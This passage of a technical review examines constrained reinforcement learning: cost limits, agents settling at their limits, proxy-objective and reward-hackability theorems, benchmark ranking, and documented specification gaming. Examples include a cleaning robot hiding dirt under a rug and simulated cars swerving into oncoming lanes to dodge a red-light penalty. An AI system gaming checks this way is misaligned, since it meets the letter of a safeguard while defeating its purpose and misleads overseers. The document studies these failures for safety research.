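Stronger guarantees can have the same gap. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) prove that their algorithm keeps to the limit with high probability from the first episode of learning. Among other things, it needs a starting policy known to be below the limit by some margin under every plausible model of the robot. This is an advance on methods that overshoot during training. But the limit still applies to the expected cost of an episode, so the policy with the disastrous fortieth episode satisfies it.

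The stricter forms of constraint are a *chance constraint* on the probability of a bad episode, a *worst-case-average constraint* (conditional value at risk, to statisticians) on the worst few per cent of episodes, and a *per-step constraint*. Here is how two policies do under each, with thresholds chosen for illustration:

| Requirement | 25 breaches in every episode | 39 clean episodes, then one with 1,000 breaches |
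|---|---|---|
| Average cost at most 25 | Passes (25) | Passes (25) |
| At most 1% of episodes with a cost of 100 or more | Passes (0%) | Fails (2.5%) |
| Average over the worst 5% of episodes at most 25 | Passes (25) | Fails (500) |
| No breach at any step | Fails | Fails |

The chance constraint counts bad episodes regardless of how bad they are. If the designer tolerated 5 per cent of them, a policy with one bad episode in 40 would pass whether that episode had 100 breaches or 1,000. The worst-case average depends on severity, so if 39 episodes were clean, the fortieth could have at most 50 breaches. The per-step constraint forbids every breach, so it rules out both policies, but it permits the robot that brushes the edge of the disc. Tighter forms of a stand-in constraint reduce breaches without changing what counts as one, so they all still allow harm that falls outside the definition.

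*From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) turns a limit on total cost into a limit on each step. A filter divides the unused part of the total limit by the number of steps left, and blocks any action with a higher cost than that. Consider this rule alone, with a cost of 1 for a breach and 0 otherwise, and a total limit of 25 over 1,000 steps. The per-step limit starts at 0.025, so the filter blocks every breach at first. If no breach gets through, the per-step limit rises as the steps run out and passes 1 with 24 steps left. From then on, the robot can breach the constraint at every remaining step.

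Tomashevskiy avoids this by using a graded cost based on distance to other vehicles and cutting the allowance in heavy or changing traffic. In four simulated driving tasks, the filter reduced the average collision rate from 8.2 to 0.7 per cent. At the middle of three levels of changing traffic, the minimum distance to other vehicles or unsafe boundaries was also smaller with the filter in all four tasks. Distance is also only a stand-in for safety, and here smaller distances accompanied fewer collisions.

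### Does safety stop improving at the threshold?

Ray and colleagues justify a limit, rather than a penalty on every unit of cost, by assuming that safety has a saturation point. The boundary theorem makes this assumption much more important. Using everything the limit allows does no harm if safety really is flat below the threshold, but if harm rises smoothly, the learner moves to the most harmful point the limit permits.

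A speed cap of 1 metre per second shows the difference. In the table below, one imaginary harm curve is a step at the cap, and the other rises with the square of speed, as kinetic energy does:

| Speed (m/s) | Cost | Harm on the step curve | Harm on the rising curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.06 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 0.56 |
| 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 1.05 | 1 | 1 | 1.10 |

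Suppose people used to drive this robot at about half a metre per second, and a trained policy now drives it at exactly 1. The step curve has the same value at both speeds, but on the rising curve harm has quadrupled without any breach of the limit. Going from 1.00 to 1.05 would add only another 10 per cent to the harm, yet only that second increase would raise the cost.

Real curves may well fall between the two: flat, then steep, then flat again. A cap set where the steep part begins would then behave much like one set at the step. Only injury data can show which shape is right. Whatever the shape, a designer can avoid the problem by choosing a cap at which the harm is acceptable even if the robot drives at the cap all day. The problem arises when somebody picks a cap because it worked for operators who rarely went near it.

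Ray and colleagues don't consistently assume that safety stops improving once cost is below the limit. The safety score they recommend, the average cost over all of training, includes costs below the limit because they think equal sums of cost typically mean equal amounts of risk. If two agents both satisfy the constraint and earn the same return, they prefer the one with the lower score. Some of the cost in that score comes from early training, when agents are often over the limit. Even so, if equal sums of cost mean equal risk, reducing cost from the limit of 25 to 10 makes a system safer.

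### Objectives that leave something out

A separate line of theory, mostly about rewards, covers what happens when a learner maximises an objective that omits something people care about. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a person who cares about several attributes of the world and a robot whose objective includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so more of one attribute eventually means less of another. For a delivery robot, the attributes might be speed of delivery, distance from people and quietness, with only speed in the objective.

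They prove that if the robot's optimisation settles down, every unmentioned attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If the robot still kept some distance from people, it could trade a little of that distance for a little more speed, so it would not have finished optimising. They point out that this may be harmless if the lowest value isn't too bad. A second theorem covers the case where it is too bad. It requires, loosely, that pushing any attribute far enough leads to something impossible or undesirable, and that at least one unmentioned attribute can fall very low. Optimising the incomplete objective then eventually leaves the person worse off than any given level, whichever optimisation algorithm is used.

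This carries over to constraints rather neatly. In the model, a limit acts as a raised floor. Without one, distance from people falls to zero, and with a forbidden disc of 1 metre around each person it falls to 1 metre and stays there, which is the brushing of the disc again. The limit also prevents the ruinous outcome for that attribute, since the second theorem needs a low floor. So constraints do help, but only with what they mention. If contact force appears in neither the reward nor a constraint, and pressing harder gets the parcel there sooner, the original result applies to it in full. (If pressing harder gains nothing, there is no pressure on it either way.)

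One of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's remedies is a constraint that holds every attribute the objective leaves out at its starting value. With a suitable objective, each gain for the robot is then an equal gain for the person. They concede that this is hard to do when the set of attributes is large and unknown. In their other remedy, the person revises the objective at regular intervals, and the robot changes the world slowly enough for the revisions to keep up. The equivalent for a speed cap would be to observe how the trained robot moves and then adjust the cap.

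Skalse and colleagues call a true reward and a stand-in for it *hackable* if the two rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. For example, suppose somebody wants the attic, bedroom and kitchen cleaned and values them equally, but rewards the robot only for the attic. The stand-in ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, while the true reward ranks it below.

Their main theorem is that nearly every stand-in is hackable. If a set of policies contains some policy and all small variations on it, a pair of rewards is hackable on that set unless one reward is constant there or both rank all the policies identically. The total for each reward is a weighted sum over the same occupancy table, so it has a single direction of improvement. If the two directions differ, some small change to a policy raises one total and lowers the other. Considering only nearly optimal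 policies doesn't help, because they also include a policy with all its small variations.

Skalse and colleagues prove that useful unhackable stand-ins exist when the list of policies is finite. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a missing condition to that proof and examines the same question for simulators that get the physics slightly wrong. The negative result for large sets of policies carries over to these simulators, but the positive result for finite lists does not. This matters for constrained learning because most cost figures come from simulators.

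The ranking theorem applies to a stand-in cost and the harm it represents, as long as the harm adds up step by step. Unless the cost ranks policies exactly as harm does, it ranks at least two policies the wrong way round. Under the speed cap, for example, one policy might always drive at 0.95 metres per second, while another drives at 0.3 for nine-tenths of the time and at 1.05 for the rest. The first has the lower cost because it never breaches the cap, but its average harm on the rising curve is 0.90, against 0.19 for the second.

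But a constrained learner only has to keep total cost under the limit while it maximises reward, so a cost that ranks policies wrongly does damage only when a harmful policy meets the limit and the reward favours it. Both conditions hold in the speed example, since the constant 0.95 also covers more ground. They may not hold elsewhere, and Skalse and colleagues stress that hackability does not guarantee hacking. They list constrained learning among the possible alternatives to maximising a reward, but it is only a partial one, because the limit does not repair the reward. If a policy is strictly below the limit, so are all small enough variations on it, and among those the theorem still applies to the reward.

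The theorem also does not establish how often optimisation makes things worse. Karwowski and colleagues measured this by training on stand-in rewards in thousands of small artificial problems. In 19.3 per cent of their experiments, the true reward rose at first and then fell as they optimised the stand-in harder. This suggests that the effect is common but not universal. They drew the rewards at random and used no constraints, so the figure is not an estimate for robots.

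### When the reward favours what the limit misses

Whether optimising a stand-in helps or hurts depends a good deal on extreme cases. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) treats a stand-in measure as the true goal plus an error. If very large errors are more common than very large values of the goal, the highest scores come mostly from error, and choosing by score becomes harmful. The damage is slight when very large errors are rare.

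Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026) extend this idea to constraints in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*. They study a language model that writes N answers to a prompt. A learned filter discards the answers it classes as unsafe, and the system returns the remaining answer with the highest predicted reward. Some unsafe answers get past the filter, which they call *contamination*. Choosing by reward may then pick those answers more often than chance would, which they call *amplification*. The effect of a limit that measures harm imperfectly can therefore be analysed separately from the effect that optimisation adds.

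Put a robot in place of the language model. Suppose that 1 per cent of its possible ways of crossing a room satisfy the speed cap but would hurt somebody, and that these are all faster than any safe way. Picking one at random is harmful one time in a hundred. Picking the fastest of N is harmful whenever the sample contains at least one of them, which has probability

$$1-(1-0.01)^N$$

If a cap is right about 99 per cent of candidates but lets through the other 1 per cent, which are unsafe, the chance of choosing an unsafe one is 63 per cent with 100 candidates and 99 per cent with 500. Wachi and colleagues show that even a much more accurate filter may only delay the problem. If one candidate in a thousand is unsafe and slips through, the chance reaches 95 per cent with about 3,000 candidates.

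These results depend on the reward favouring the harmful candidates. If the fastest crossing were a safe one, a longer search would make harm less likely. Predicting harm therefore requires knowing which behaviour earns the highest reward under the limit, not just how accurate the limit is on average. For a robot rewarded for speed, it seems quite plausible that this behaviour doesn't slow down for people, but that is a guess about the task, not part of the theorem. The results also assume that whole trajectories are drawn independently from a fixed policy. Reinforcement learning changes the policy during training, so the percentages don't transfer to it.

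Wachi and colleagues also prove a bound on amplification for any method that stays close to ordinary behaviour. Let κ be the share of harmful behaviour among everything that ordinarily passes the limit, and let C measure how far the method concentrates on particular behaviours, with C = 1 meaning that it doesn't. The probability of harm then differs from κ by at most

$$\sqrt{(C-1)\,\kappa\,(1-\kappa)}$$

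When κ is 1 per cent and C is 2, the probability of harm is at most about 11 per cent, however many candidates the method considers. When C is 1, the probability is exactly 1 per cent, and deliberately lowering it further requires a better limit.

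## How close trained agents run to their limits

In theory, the best policy's cost exactly equals the limit whenever the constraint is active, but published results include trained agents that stay well below the limit and others that exceed it.

### The first results, from 2019

Ray and colleagues tested constrained algorithms on 18 Safety Gym tasks, training each one three times per task with a cost limit of 25. They scaled the results so that an unconstrained agent, trained with a standard algorithm called PPO, has a return of 1 and a violation of 1. The violation is the agent's excess cost as a share of the unconstrained agent's excess:

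$$\text{violation}=\frac{\max(0,\ J_c-d)}{J_c^{\text{PPO}}-d}$$

For example, if the unconstrained agent has an average cost of 125 on a task, a violation of 0.1 means an average cost of 35.

| Algorithm | Return | Violation |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, unconstrained | 1 | 1 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 |

The two Lagrangian methods add an adjustable penalty weight to standard algorithms. CPO instead calculates a new penalty at each update by approximating how the cost will change. It exceeded the limit on almost every task, which Ray and colleagues attribute to errors in that approximation.

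The figure of 0.24 is an average over very different robots, including one that made no progress and so could easily stay within a limit. PPO-Lagrangian achieved about 0.35 of the unconstrained return with the simplest robot and 0.37 with the wheeled car, but none with the four-legged Doggo, which had learned to walk under unconstrained PPO.

This measure shows when agents exceed the limit but not how far below it they stay, because average costs of 24 and 2 both score zero. Its one advantage over a plain average is that training runs below the limit can't offset runs above it.

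### Costs that settle on the limit

The later benchmarks report the costs themselves. In HASARD, Tomilin and colleagues trained each algorithm five times per task, for 500 million steps, and averaged the last ten measurements. The cost limit appears to be 50 in three tasks and 5 in the other three, judging by which results they mark as safe. One of the algorithms, PPO-PID, is PPO with Stooke and colleagues' damped version of the Lagrangian update.

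| Task | Limit | PPO-PID, levels 1 / 2 / 3 | PPO-Lagrangian, levels 1 / 2 / 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying weapons | 50 | 49.8 / 50.3 / 33.9 | 52.4 / 53.5 / 31.9 |
| Crossing lava | 50 | 50.5 / 50.4 / 49.0 | 52.0 / 53.1 / 52.5 |
| Descending a cave | 50 | 43.9 / 50.8 / 49.6 | 45.0 / 52.4 / 35.0 |
| Collecting health items | 5 | 4.9 / 5.2 / 5.1 | 5.3 / 5.7 / 9.7 |
| Shooting near bystanders | 5 | 5.0 / 5.1 / 5.0 | 5.6 / 5.6 / 5.3 |
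| Detonating barrels | 5 | 5.3 / 4.9 / 4.9 | 5.6 / 5.3 / 5.3 |

PPO-PID ends within 5 per cent of the limit in 16 of the 18 cases, half the time slightly above it. PPO-Lagrangian ends above the limit in 15. In the shooting task, where the cost is the number of neutral creatures killed, an unconstrained agent kills between 41 and 84 per episode, depending on the level. With the constraint, that falls to about 5 and then levels off.

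The easiest level of the cave task suggests that agents can run close to their cost limit without gaining reward from it. PPO-PID earned a reward of 232 there with a cost of 43.9 in fall damage. A simpler agent, trained to maximise reward minus cost with no limit, earned 238 with a cost of 0.7, so a nearly harmless route was available at no loss of reward. PPO-PID's penalty fades once the cost is under the limit, so its training gives it little incentive to find that route.

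Agents in CRAX also ran close to their limit. Tomilin and colleagues varied the training settings one at a time, with three runs for each, and three methods (PPO-Lagrangian, PPO-PID and FOCOPS) stayed within about 1.5 of the cost limit of 25 on the Goal and Push tasks in all but one configuration. On Push, changing the shared settings moved PPO-Lagrangian's reward from 4.7 to 81.2, while its cost stayed between 24.6 and 25.1. Presumably the worst agent's costs came from blundering into hazards and the best agent's from useful shortcuts, but the penalty treats the two alike and stops driving cost down once it reaches 25.

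A cost close to the limit is therefore as much evidence about the penalty as about the learner's skill. It is also fairly reproducible. When Tomilin and colleagues trained the four-legged Ant under the same speed cap ten times each in the CRAX and Safety-Gymnasium simulators, the cost oscillated around 25 and the reward was near 3,000 in both.

Competence matters too. On the hardest level of HASARD's health-item task, PPO-PID reached a reward of 6.7 at a cost of 3.9 when it trained on that level from the start. With the same number of steps spread over the three levels in order of difficulty, it reached 18.8 at a cost of 4.9. Better training nearly tripled the reward and also used up most of the slack. (In the shooting task, the same change of training raised the reward by a third and left the cost slightly above 5, where it had already been.)

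Agents also adjust their cost when the limit changes. In CRAX, Tomilin and colleagues trained PPO-Lagrangian with limits of 15, 25 and 35, and the cost adapted to each. Loosening the limit from 25 to 35 gained much less reward than tightening it to 15 lost, but the agents incurred the extra cost anyway.

### Agents that stop short

CRAX also contains a large body of contrary evidence. Its main results cover eight tasks at three levels, with ten training runs each and 128 test episodes per final policy. The table below counts the cases in which the final average cost is within 10 per cent of the limit, that is, between 22.5 and 27.5:

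| Method | Goal, Push, Circle and Reach | Velocity, Height, Lift and Pathway |
|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 8 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| PPO-PID | 9 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| FOCOPS | 11 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

The left column covers steering and reaching, and the right column covers walking. On the walking tasks, all three of these methods end well below the limit at every level.

In some of these cases the constraint isn't active, because even unconstrained PPO averages below the limit, with a cost of 20.2 on the easiest Height level and 15.0 on the easiest Pathway level. In others the agent never learned the task. On the hardest Lift level, where the six-legged Spider has to keep four feet off the ground, all three methods get a reward of 0.0 at a cost below 2.

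The constraint is certainly active in the Humanoid's speed task, since the cost is above 1,100 without it. PPO-Lagrangian ends at 12.0 on the easiest level, less than half its limit. But if each step over the cap adds 1 to the cost, the agent has only 13 unused steps in an episode of 2,000. Going faster for those steps would hardly increase the distance covered, so the agent gains little in training from using them. An agent can leave half its cost limit unused and still spend nearly the whole episode just under the speed cap, because the cost doesn't measure how close to the cap it runs.

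The choice of algorithm can also affect how close an agent runs to its limit. SAC-Lagrangian, which learns from a store of past experience, ended with a cost of 5.4 on CRAX's Goal task and 0.4 on the Ant's speed task, where PPO-Lagrangian used most of the limit. It also earned less reward than PPO-Lagrangian on both.

Fan and colleagues report a similar result and treat it as a fault to correct. On one Safety-Gymnasium navigation task, they compared their boundary-seeking method with two older ones, CRPO and ESPO. CRPO takes a step to improve reward when the estimated cost is within the limit and to reduce cost when it isn't. ESPO adjusts each step according to whether improving reward conflicts with reducing cost. Both older methods settled well inside the limit, while the new method stayed close to it and earned more reward.

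Fan and colleagues' main diagnostic is *boundary proximity*, the absolute difference between the measured cost and the limit, where smaller is better. With a limit of 25, agents with costs of 20 and 30 get the same score, and so do an agent that never does anything unsafe, with a cost of 0, and one with a cost of 50. Fan and colleagues also report cost and reward, and they warn that the gap alone is not a reliable guide to lost reward.

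Their finding about CRPO doesn't carry over to CRAX, where the same algorithm ended at 24.8 on the easiest Goal level. The comparison isn't clean, because CRAX's hazards are denser and its agents trained for 500 million steps, but it suggests that stopping short of the limit depends on more than the algorithm. On CRAX's walking tasks, CRPO stopped short on Pathway, at around 7, but not on the Humanoid's speed task, where it ended at 29 or more.

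### How agents end up over the limit

An agent that aims for the limit needs an accurate estimate of its own cost. In most of these methods, a second network, the cost critic, predicts how much cost will follow from a given state and action. Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025) compared such predictions with true values, obtained by averaging over 1,000 episodes, in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*. The predictions were consistently too low in both CPO and the PID version of the Lagrangian method.

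Their explanation is that choosing the action with the lowest predicted cost favours actions whose predictions happen to be too low. Suppose two actions both have a true cost of 10, and the critic independently predicts either 8 or 12 for each, with equal probability. Each prediction is right on average, but the lower of the two is 8 three times out of four and 12 otherwise, so it averages 9. Because the critic learns from its own predictions about later steps, the error builds up, and high-cost states come to look safe.

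Here optimisation does make a measurement error worse, but the error is in predicting the cost, not in how well the cost represents harm. It would occur even if a speed cap represented harm perfectly.

Gao and colleagues' remedy is to keep a memory of states where the agent incurred a cost and to add an artificial cost for returning to similar ones. Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025), in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, tackle a related problem. They observe that many methods become unstable near the limit, partly because the penalty switches on only after a breach. They therefore give the agent a small bonus for being inside. If x is the estimated cost minus the limit, the penalty is x when the agent is over the limit, and when it is under the limit the penalty becomes

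$$\alpha\left(e^{x/\alpha}-1\right)$$

which is negative, and so acts as a bonus, but never falls below −α. The pull towards a lower cost is at full strength at the limit and weakens quickly inside it. With α at 0.5, it drops to 37 per cent of full strength half a unit inside and to about 2 per cent two units inside.

The bonus is deliberately small, because an agent given too large a bonus would never risk going to the goal. Hazra and colleagues found that α = 0.5 gave the best compliance on two speed-capped robots, with a reasonable reward. Lowering α to 0.1 increased the reward but led to frequent violations, while raising it above 0.5 didn't improve compliance much.

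Other designers have gone the opposite way and made sure that nothing discourages cost until the allowance is nearly gone. Zhang and Guo (2025), in *Safety Modulation*, multiply the reward by a factor that depends on the total cost expected for the episode. With the settings they use to illustrate it, and a limit of 25, the factor works out as follows:

| Expected total cost | Reward multiplied by |
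|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 20 | 0.996 |
| 23 | 0.89 |
| 24 | 0.67 |
| 25 | 0 |
| 26 | −2 |
| 27 | −8 |

An agent with a predicted total cost of 20 keeps 99.6 per cent of its reward, so it has almost no incentive to reduce that cost to 10. This matches the constrained problem, which doesn't distinguish between costs below the limit, but it leaves little margin if the critic underestimates the cost by two units.

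Final costs also don't show whether an agent exceeded the limit during training. In CRAX's Humanoid speed task, PPO-Lagrangian, PPO-PID and a penalty method called P3O all exceeded the limit during training but ended within it. P3O's excess, averaged over all of training, was larger than the limit itself. These episodes do no damage in a simulator, but a real robot trained the same way would have physically carried them out.

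### How benchmarks rank safe agents

CRAX counts a "win" for the method with the highest reward among those with an average cost below 25. On the easiest Circle level, CRPO wins with a reward of 114.5 and a cost of 24.7. The agent that subtracts cost from reward earned 9 per cent less reward (103.8) with less than half the cost (11.9), but the win criterion gives no credit for staying further below the limit. On the hardest level of the same task, CRPO again had the higher reward but lost to FOCOPS because CRPO's cost was 25.3.

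HASARD highlights results by the same rule. On the middle level of the shooting task, PPO-PID scored 27.2 and killed an average of 5.12 bystanders, while PPO-Sauté scored 6.4 and killed 3.21. HASARD highlights PPO-Sauté because it had the best score among the methods that killed fewer than 5. If PPO-PID had killed 0.2 fewer bystanders on average, it would have been highlighted instead, even though it would still have killed more than PPO-Sauté.

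Ray and colleagues' rules from 2019 were less one-sided. They too ranked every agent that breaks the limit below every agent that meets it. Among those that meet it, however, one agent ranks above another only if it is better on either return or average cost over training, and no worse on the other. If one of these agents has both higher return and higher cost than another, the rules don't rank either above the other.

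The newer convention changes which methods look good. Of CRAX's 24 cases, PPO-Lagrangian meets the limit in 96 per cent, more than any other method, but wins only 2. P3O meets it in 71 per cent and wins 8. The vocabulary has changed too. Tomilin and colleagues describe some agents on the Pathway task as overly conservative because they "underutilize the available safety budget", and credit others with using it better.

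There is a good argument for ranking this way. The limit is meant to be the highest acceptable cost, and a designer who wants less can lower it. Ranking by cost would also put the motionless Doggo first, which would not be useful. In a test of algorithms, hitting a target precisely is a useful skill, whatever the target represents.

Nobody chose the limits in these benchmarks for the reason the argument assumes, which is that costs below them are harmless. Ranking algorithms by reward also adds a second round of selection after training. Each algorithm pushes its agents towards the limit, and researchers will tend to keep the algorithms whose agents get closest to it without going over.

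### What an average cost leaves out

All of these costs are averages over many episodes, and usually over several training runs too. Averaging over episodes can hide an occasional disastrous one. Averaging over runs can hide differences between the trained agents: an average of 25 could come from one run that ended at 40 and another that ended at 10, which is a poor result for anyone deploying the agent from the first run.

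CRAX has the data to check for both problems. With ten runs and 128 test episodes per run, it has 1,280 final episodes for every method on each task and level. The worst 5 per cent would be 64 episodes, enough for a rough estimate of how bad the worst episodes are. Publishing that estimate next to the average would take one more column.

Physical distance from a hazard is harder to recover from the total cost. In a task with 1-or-0 costs, the total counts the steps an agent spends inside hazards. Every other step has zero cost, whether the agent is a centimetre away or across the room. CRAX's graded hazards add some information about depth, but a total of 25 can still mean many shallow incursions or a few deep ones.

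CRAX plots some of the agents' paths. In one episode of the Goal task, the unconstrained agent cuts straight through hazards and reaches 33 goals, while CRPO's agent goes around most of the hazards and reaches 31. In one episode of the hardest Circle level, the unconstrained agent spends the whole time outside the permitted area, while CRPO's agent makes a tighter loop inside it and briefly grazes one hazard. CRPO's path looks like the one theory predicts, close to the edge and occasionally over it. But these are single episodes picked to illustrate a contrast, and they don't show the distribution of the agents' distances from their limits.

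Tomashevskiy's driving simulations come closest to measuring clearance. In them, a filter reduced collisions while the minimum distance to other vehicles or unsafe boundaries shrank. Smaller clearance therefore doesn't necessarily mean greater danger. A skilled driver can pass nearer to a parked car than a learner does and still be less likely to hit it. To find out whether running physically close to a boundary is dangerous, a researcher would have to record both distance and collisions, and ideally speed.

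### Margins on real robots

All the costs above come from simulators, where exceeding a limit by 2 per cent does no damage. On a real machine, motors lag, sensors are noisy, and the floor differs slightly from the simulated one, so a policy that runs exactly at its limit in simulation may well exceed it in use. Engineers can allow for this by setting the limit below the point of damage, and some of the torque limits on Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues' simulated lunar robot include such a margin.

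That robot also has no allowance for breaches, because it can lose the rest of its reward after a single one. In tests it was over its speed cap 0.08 per cent of the time, while a limit of 25 breaches in 1,000 steps permits 2.5 per cent, about 30 times as much. The tests measured how often the robot broke the cap. They did not measure how near it stayed to the cap the rest of the time, so it could be moving at 0.249 metres per second with a cap of 0.25.

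*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) builds a margin into the algorithm for robots that continue learning after deployment. The robot starts with a cautious policy, learned from recorded data or in a simulator, and tries a more ambitious one. At each step, the algorithm adds the cost so far to a pessimistic prediction of the cost still to come if the cautious policy took over after the next action. If the sum reaches the limit, the cautious policy takes over.

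With a limit of 25 and no discounting of later steps, the ambitious policy may continue if 15 units of cost have accumulated and the pessimistic prediction for the rest of the episode is 6, for a total of 21. If the prediction rises to 11, the total is 26 and the cautious policy takes over. Wendl and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, this switching keeps the expected cost within the limit in every episode with high probability. They also tried the method on physical hardware and report that the results support the theory.

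The margin in this scheme comes from the robot's uncertainty about how it moves. When the robot knows less, its predictions are more pessimistic and the cautious policy takes over earlier. As it collects data, the predictions become tighter and the ambitious policy can go further before the cautious one intervenes. Wendl and colleagues assume in their proof that the best policy is strictly inside the limit, but it can be arbitrarily close. A robot that has learned its own dynamics well would therefore keep only a thin margin.

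## Whether agents game safety constraints

An agent that averages 24.9 under a cost limit of 25 has done exactly what its designer asked, even if the designer dislikes the result. Specification gaming is narrower: the agent meets the letter of a constraint in a way that defeats its purpose. A learner can also defeat a constraint by relying on its own prediction of future cost when that prediction is too low. To tell these apart, compare three quantities:

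| | Cost the learner predicts | Cost the environment records | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running near the limit as intended | Accurate | Within the limit | What the designer accepted |
| Exploiting a gap in the cost rule | Accurate | Within the limit | More than the designer accepted |
| Exploiting an error in the cost estimate | Too low | Over the limit | Whatever the breach causes |

Only the gap and the estimate error defeat the constraint's purpose. Neither requires intent, since training strengthens whatever behavior earned more reward. An estimate error eventually shows up in the cost record, but a gap doesn't, because the record looks the same as it would if the agent had complied with the constraint safely. Finding a gap requires a separate measure of harm or someone watching the robot.

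### A zone that makes speed cheaper

Take a forbidden zone 0.4 metres across, in a simulator that advances 0.02 seconds per step and adds 1 to the cost for each step the robot spends inside. The numbers are illustrative, but the rule is the one Safety Gym applies to its hazard circles. For a 10-kilogram robot driving straight through:

| Speed | Time inside | Cost (steps inside) | Kinetic energy |
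|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 0.8 s | 40 | 1.25 J |
| 2 m/s | 0.2 s | 10 | 20 J |

The fast crossing has a quarter of the cost of the slow one and 16 times the energy. With a cost limit of 25 per episode, a single slow crossing exceeds the limit, while two fast ones stay within it. Rewards for reaching goals already favour speed, and here the constraint does too. A Lagrangian method can make this worse, because each increase in the penalty weight makes it more valuable to spend fewer steps inside the zone. The incentive to speed up ends only when the penalty is high enough to make a detour the better option.

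A different charge would remove the incentive. If the cost per step is proportional to the speed v raised to some power p, then crossing a zone of width L in steps of length Δt has a total cost proportional to

$$v^{p}\cdot\frac{L}{v\,\Delta t}=\frac{L}{\Delta t}\,v^{\,p-1}$$

Suppose the penalty at each step is proportional to the robot's speed raised to the power p. Over a fixed distance, a flat penalty (p = 0) gives a total that falls as the robot speeds up, because it takes fewer steps. With p = 1, speed doesn't affect the total. Penalizing kinetic energy at each step (p = 2) isn't quite enough, because doubling the speed quadruples the energy but only doubles the total. The total is proportional to kinetic energy only when p = 3.

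A robot that speeds through a forbidden zone to lower its total cost has gamed the rule only if the zone stands for a danger that speed makes worse, such as a place where people walk. The total cost can't show whether trained agents do this, since a drop from 40 to 10 could also come from clipping a corner of the zone. Distinguishing the two would require logging the robot's speed in the zone.

### A constraint written for known loopholes

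*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) describes a small experiment on closing loopholes, in which a simulated cleaning robot can hide dirt instead of removing it. The robot works on a 5-by-5 grid containing four pieces of dirt and a bin. It can move, vacuum up one piece at a time, drop it in the bin, or cover dirt with a rug. A sensor counts the cells that don't look dirty, so its reading rises by 1 whether the robot picks up a piece or covers it. The true goal counts only pieces that reach the bin.

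Osei trained one agent on the sensor's reading for 500 episodes. A second agent had the same reward minus a penalty, with a cost of 1 each time it covered dirt and 1 if it was still carrying dirt when the episode ended. Neither agent had access to the true score. Their final policies did this in one 40-step episode:

| | Sensor only | Sensor and cost |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor reading at the end | 23 | 23 |
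| Pieces delivered, out of 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Times the agent covered dirt | 2 | 0 |

The sensor readings are less impressive than they look, because an agent that did nothing for the whole episode would score 20 out of a maximum of 24. The maximum is 24 because the bin never counts as clean floor, and the starting value is four lower because four cells begin dirty.

Osei also proves an exact identity for this small world:

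$$\text{proxy}=\text{true}+\text{cost}$$

Here "proxy" is the total rise in the sensor reading over the episode, "true" is the number of pieces delivered, and "cost" is the total cost. The proof is by counting. A piece of dirt can vanish from the sensor's view in three ways. If the robot delivers it, the proxy and the true score each rise by 1. If the robot covers it, or is still holding it at the end, the proxy and the cost each rise by 1. Dirt that the robot never touches adds nothing to any of the three. So if the designer could cap the cost at K in every episode, the true score would be at least the proxy minus K. With a proxy of 3 and a cap of 1, the robot must have delivered at least two pieces.

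For the second agent the reported totals are 3 = 2 + 1. It never covered dirt, so the cost of 1 means that it ended the episode holding a piece, although Osei describes the policy as free of abandonment. The penalty may explain this. Its weight is 2, but it arrives only at the last step, and the algorithm discounts later rewards by 5 per cent per step. Leaving aside a small bonus for moving in the right direction, a penalty 14 or more steps away is worth less than the 1 point the robot gets for picking the dirt up. (For the first agent, the reported totals are 2 = 0 + 2, which doesn't fit a sensor reading that rose from 20 to 23. One of those figures must be wrong or must leave something out.)

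The second agent's success isn't all due to the constraint either. Osei added 20 recorded episodes of honest cleaning and drew half of every training batch from them. In an earlier version, newer experience gradually overwrote these demonstrations, and the agent's true score fell back towards that of the agent without a constraint. The second agent also trained for 300 more episodes. Osei lists the use of one fixed layout throughout as a limitation.

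The larger limitation is that the designer knew both exploits in advance and wrote the cost to match. If the robot could also push dirt under a cupboard, the proxy would rise by 1 with no change in the true score or the cost. The identity would then fail, and the agent could exploit the proxy without adding to the cost. The experiment is good evidence that a constraint can prevent an exploit somebody has already found, but it provides little evidence about exploits nobody has noticed.

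### The red stop line

The clearest documented case of an agent gaming a physical prohibition comes from driving. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained simulated cars on a map of Tartu, Estonia, by self-play, in which copies of one policy share the roads and learn from their encounters. The reward includes a penalty for touching a stop line while its light is red. In the settings they used for testing, the penalty is 1, four times the reward for reaching a waypoint.

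The stop line spans only the lane that enters the junction, and some cars ran the red light without touching the line by swinging into the oncoming lane. The reward includes a penalty for facing the wrong way, but it is at most about 0.025 per tenth of a second. Two seconds in the oncoming lane would add up to a penalty of about 0.5, half the penalty for touching the line.

These cars never ran a red light under the training simulator's rule. Sisask and colleagues found the detour by testing the policy in CARLA, a separate driving simulator with its own list of infractions, and inspecting 110 red-light violations by hand. They attribute about 16 per cent of them, roughly 18, to the detour. The other 84 per cent weren't gaming, because the light changed after the car had crossed the line but before it was fully inside the junction. This is a violation in CARLA but not in the training simulator.

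The cars defeated the purpose of the red light by taking a detour, but Sisask and colleagues don't attribute any of the policy's 15 collisions with other vehicles to that detour.

Not every learner found the gap. Gigaflow, an earlier self-play system, had almost no red-light violations in CARLA, with 0.01 on one set of routes compared with 2.20 for the Tartu policy. As far as Sisask and colleagues can tell, Gigaflow modelled the lights and the penalty in much the same way as the Tartu policy did. But its network was about ten times larger and it trained on CARLA's own style of map, and nobody has tested which of these differences mattered.

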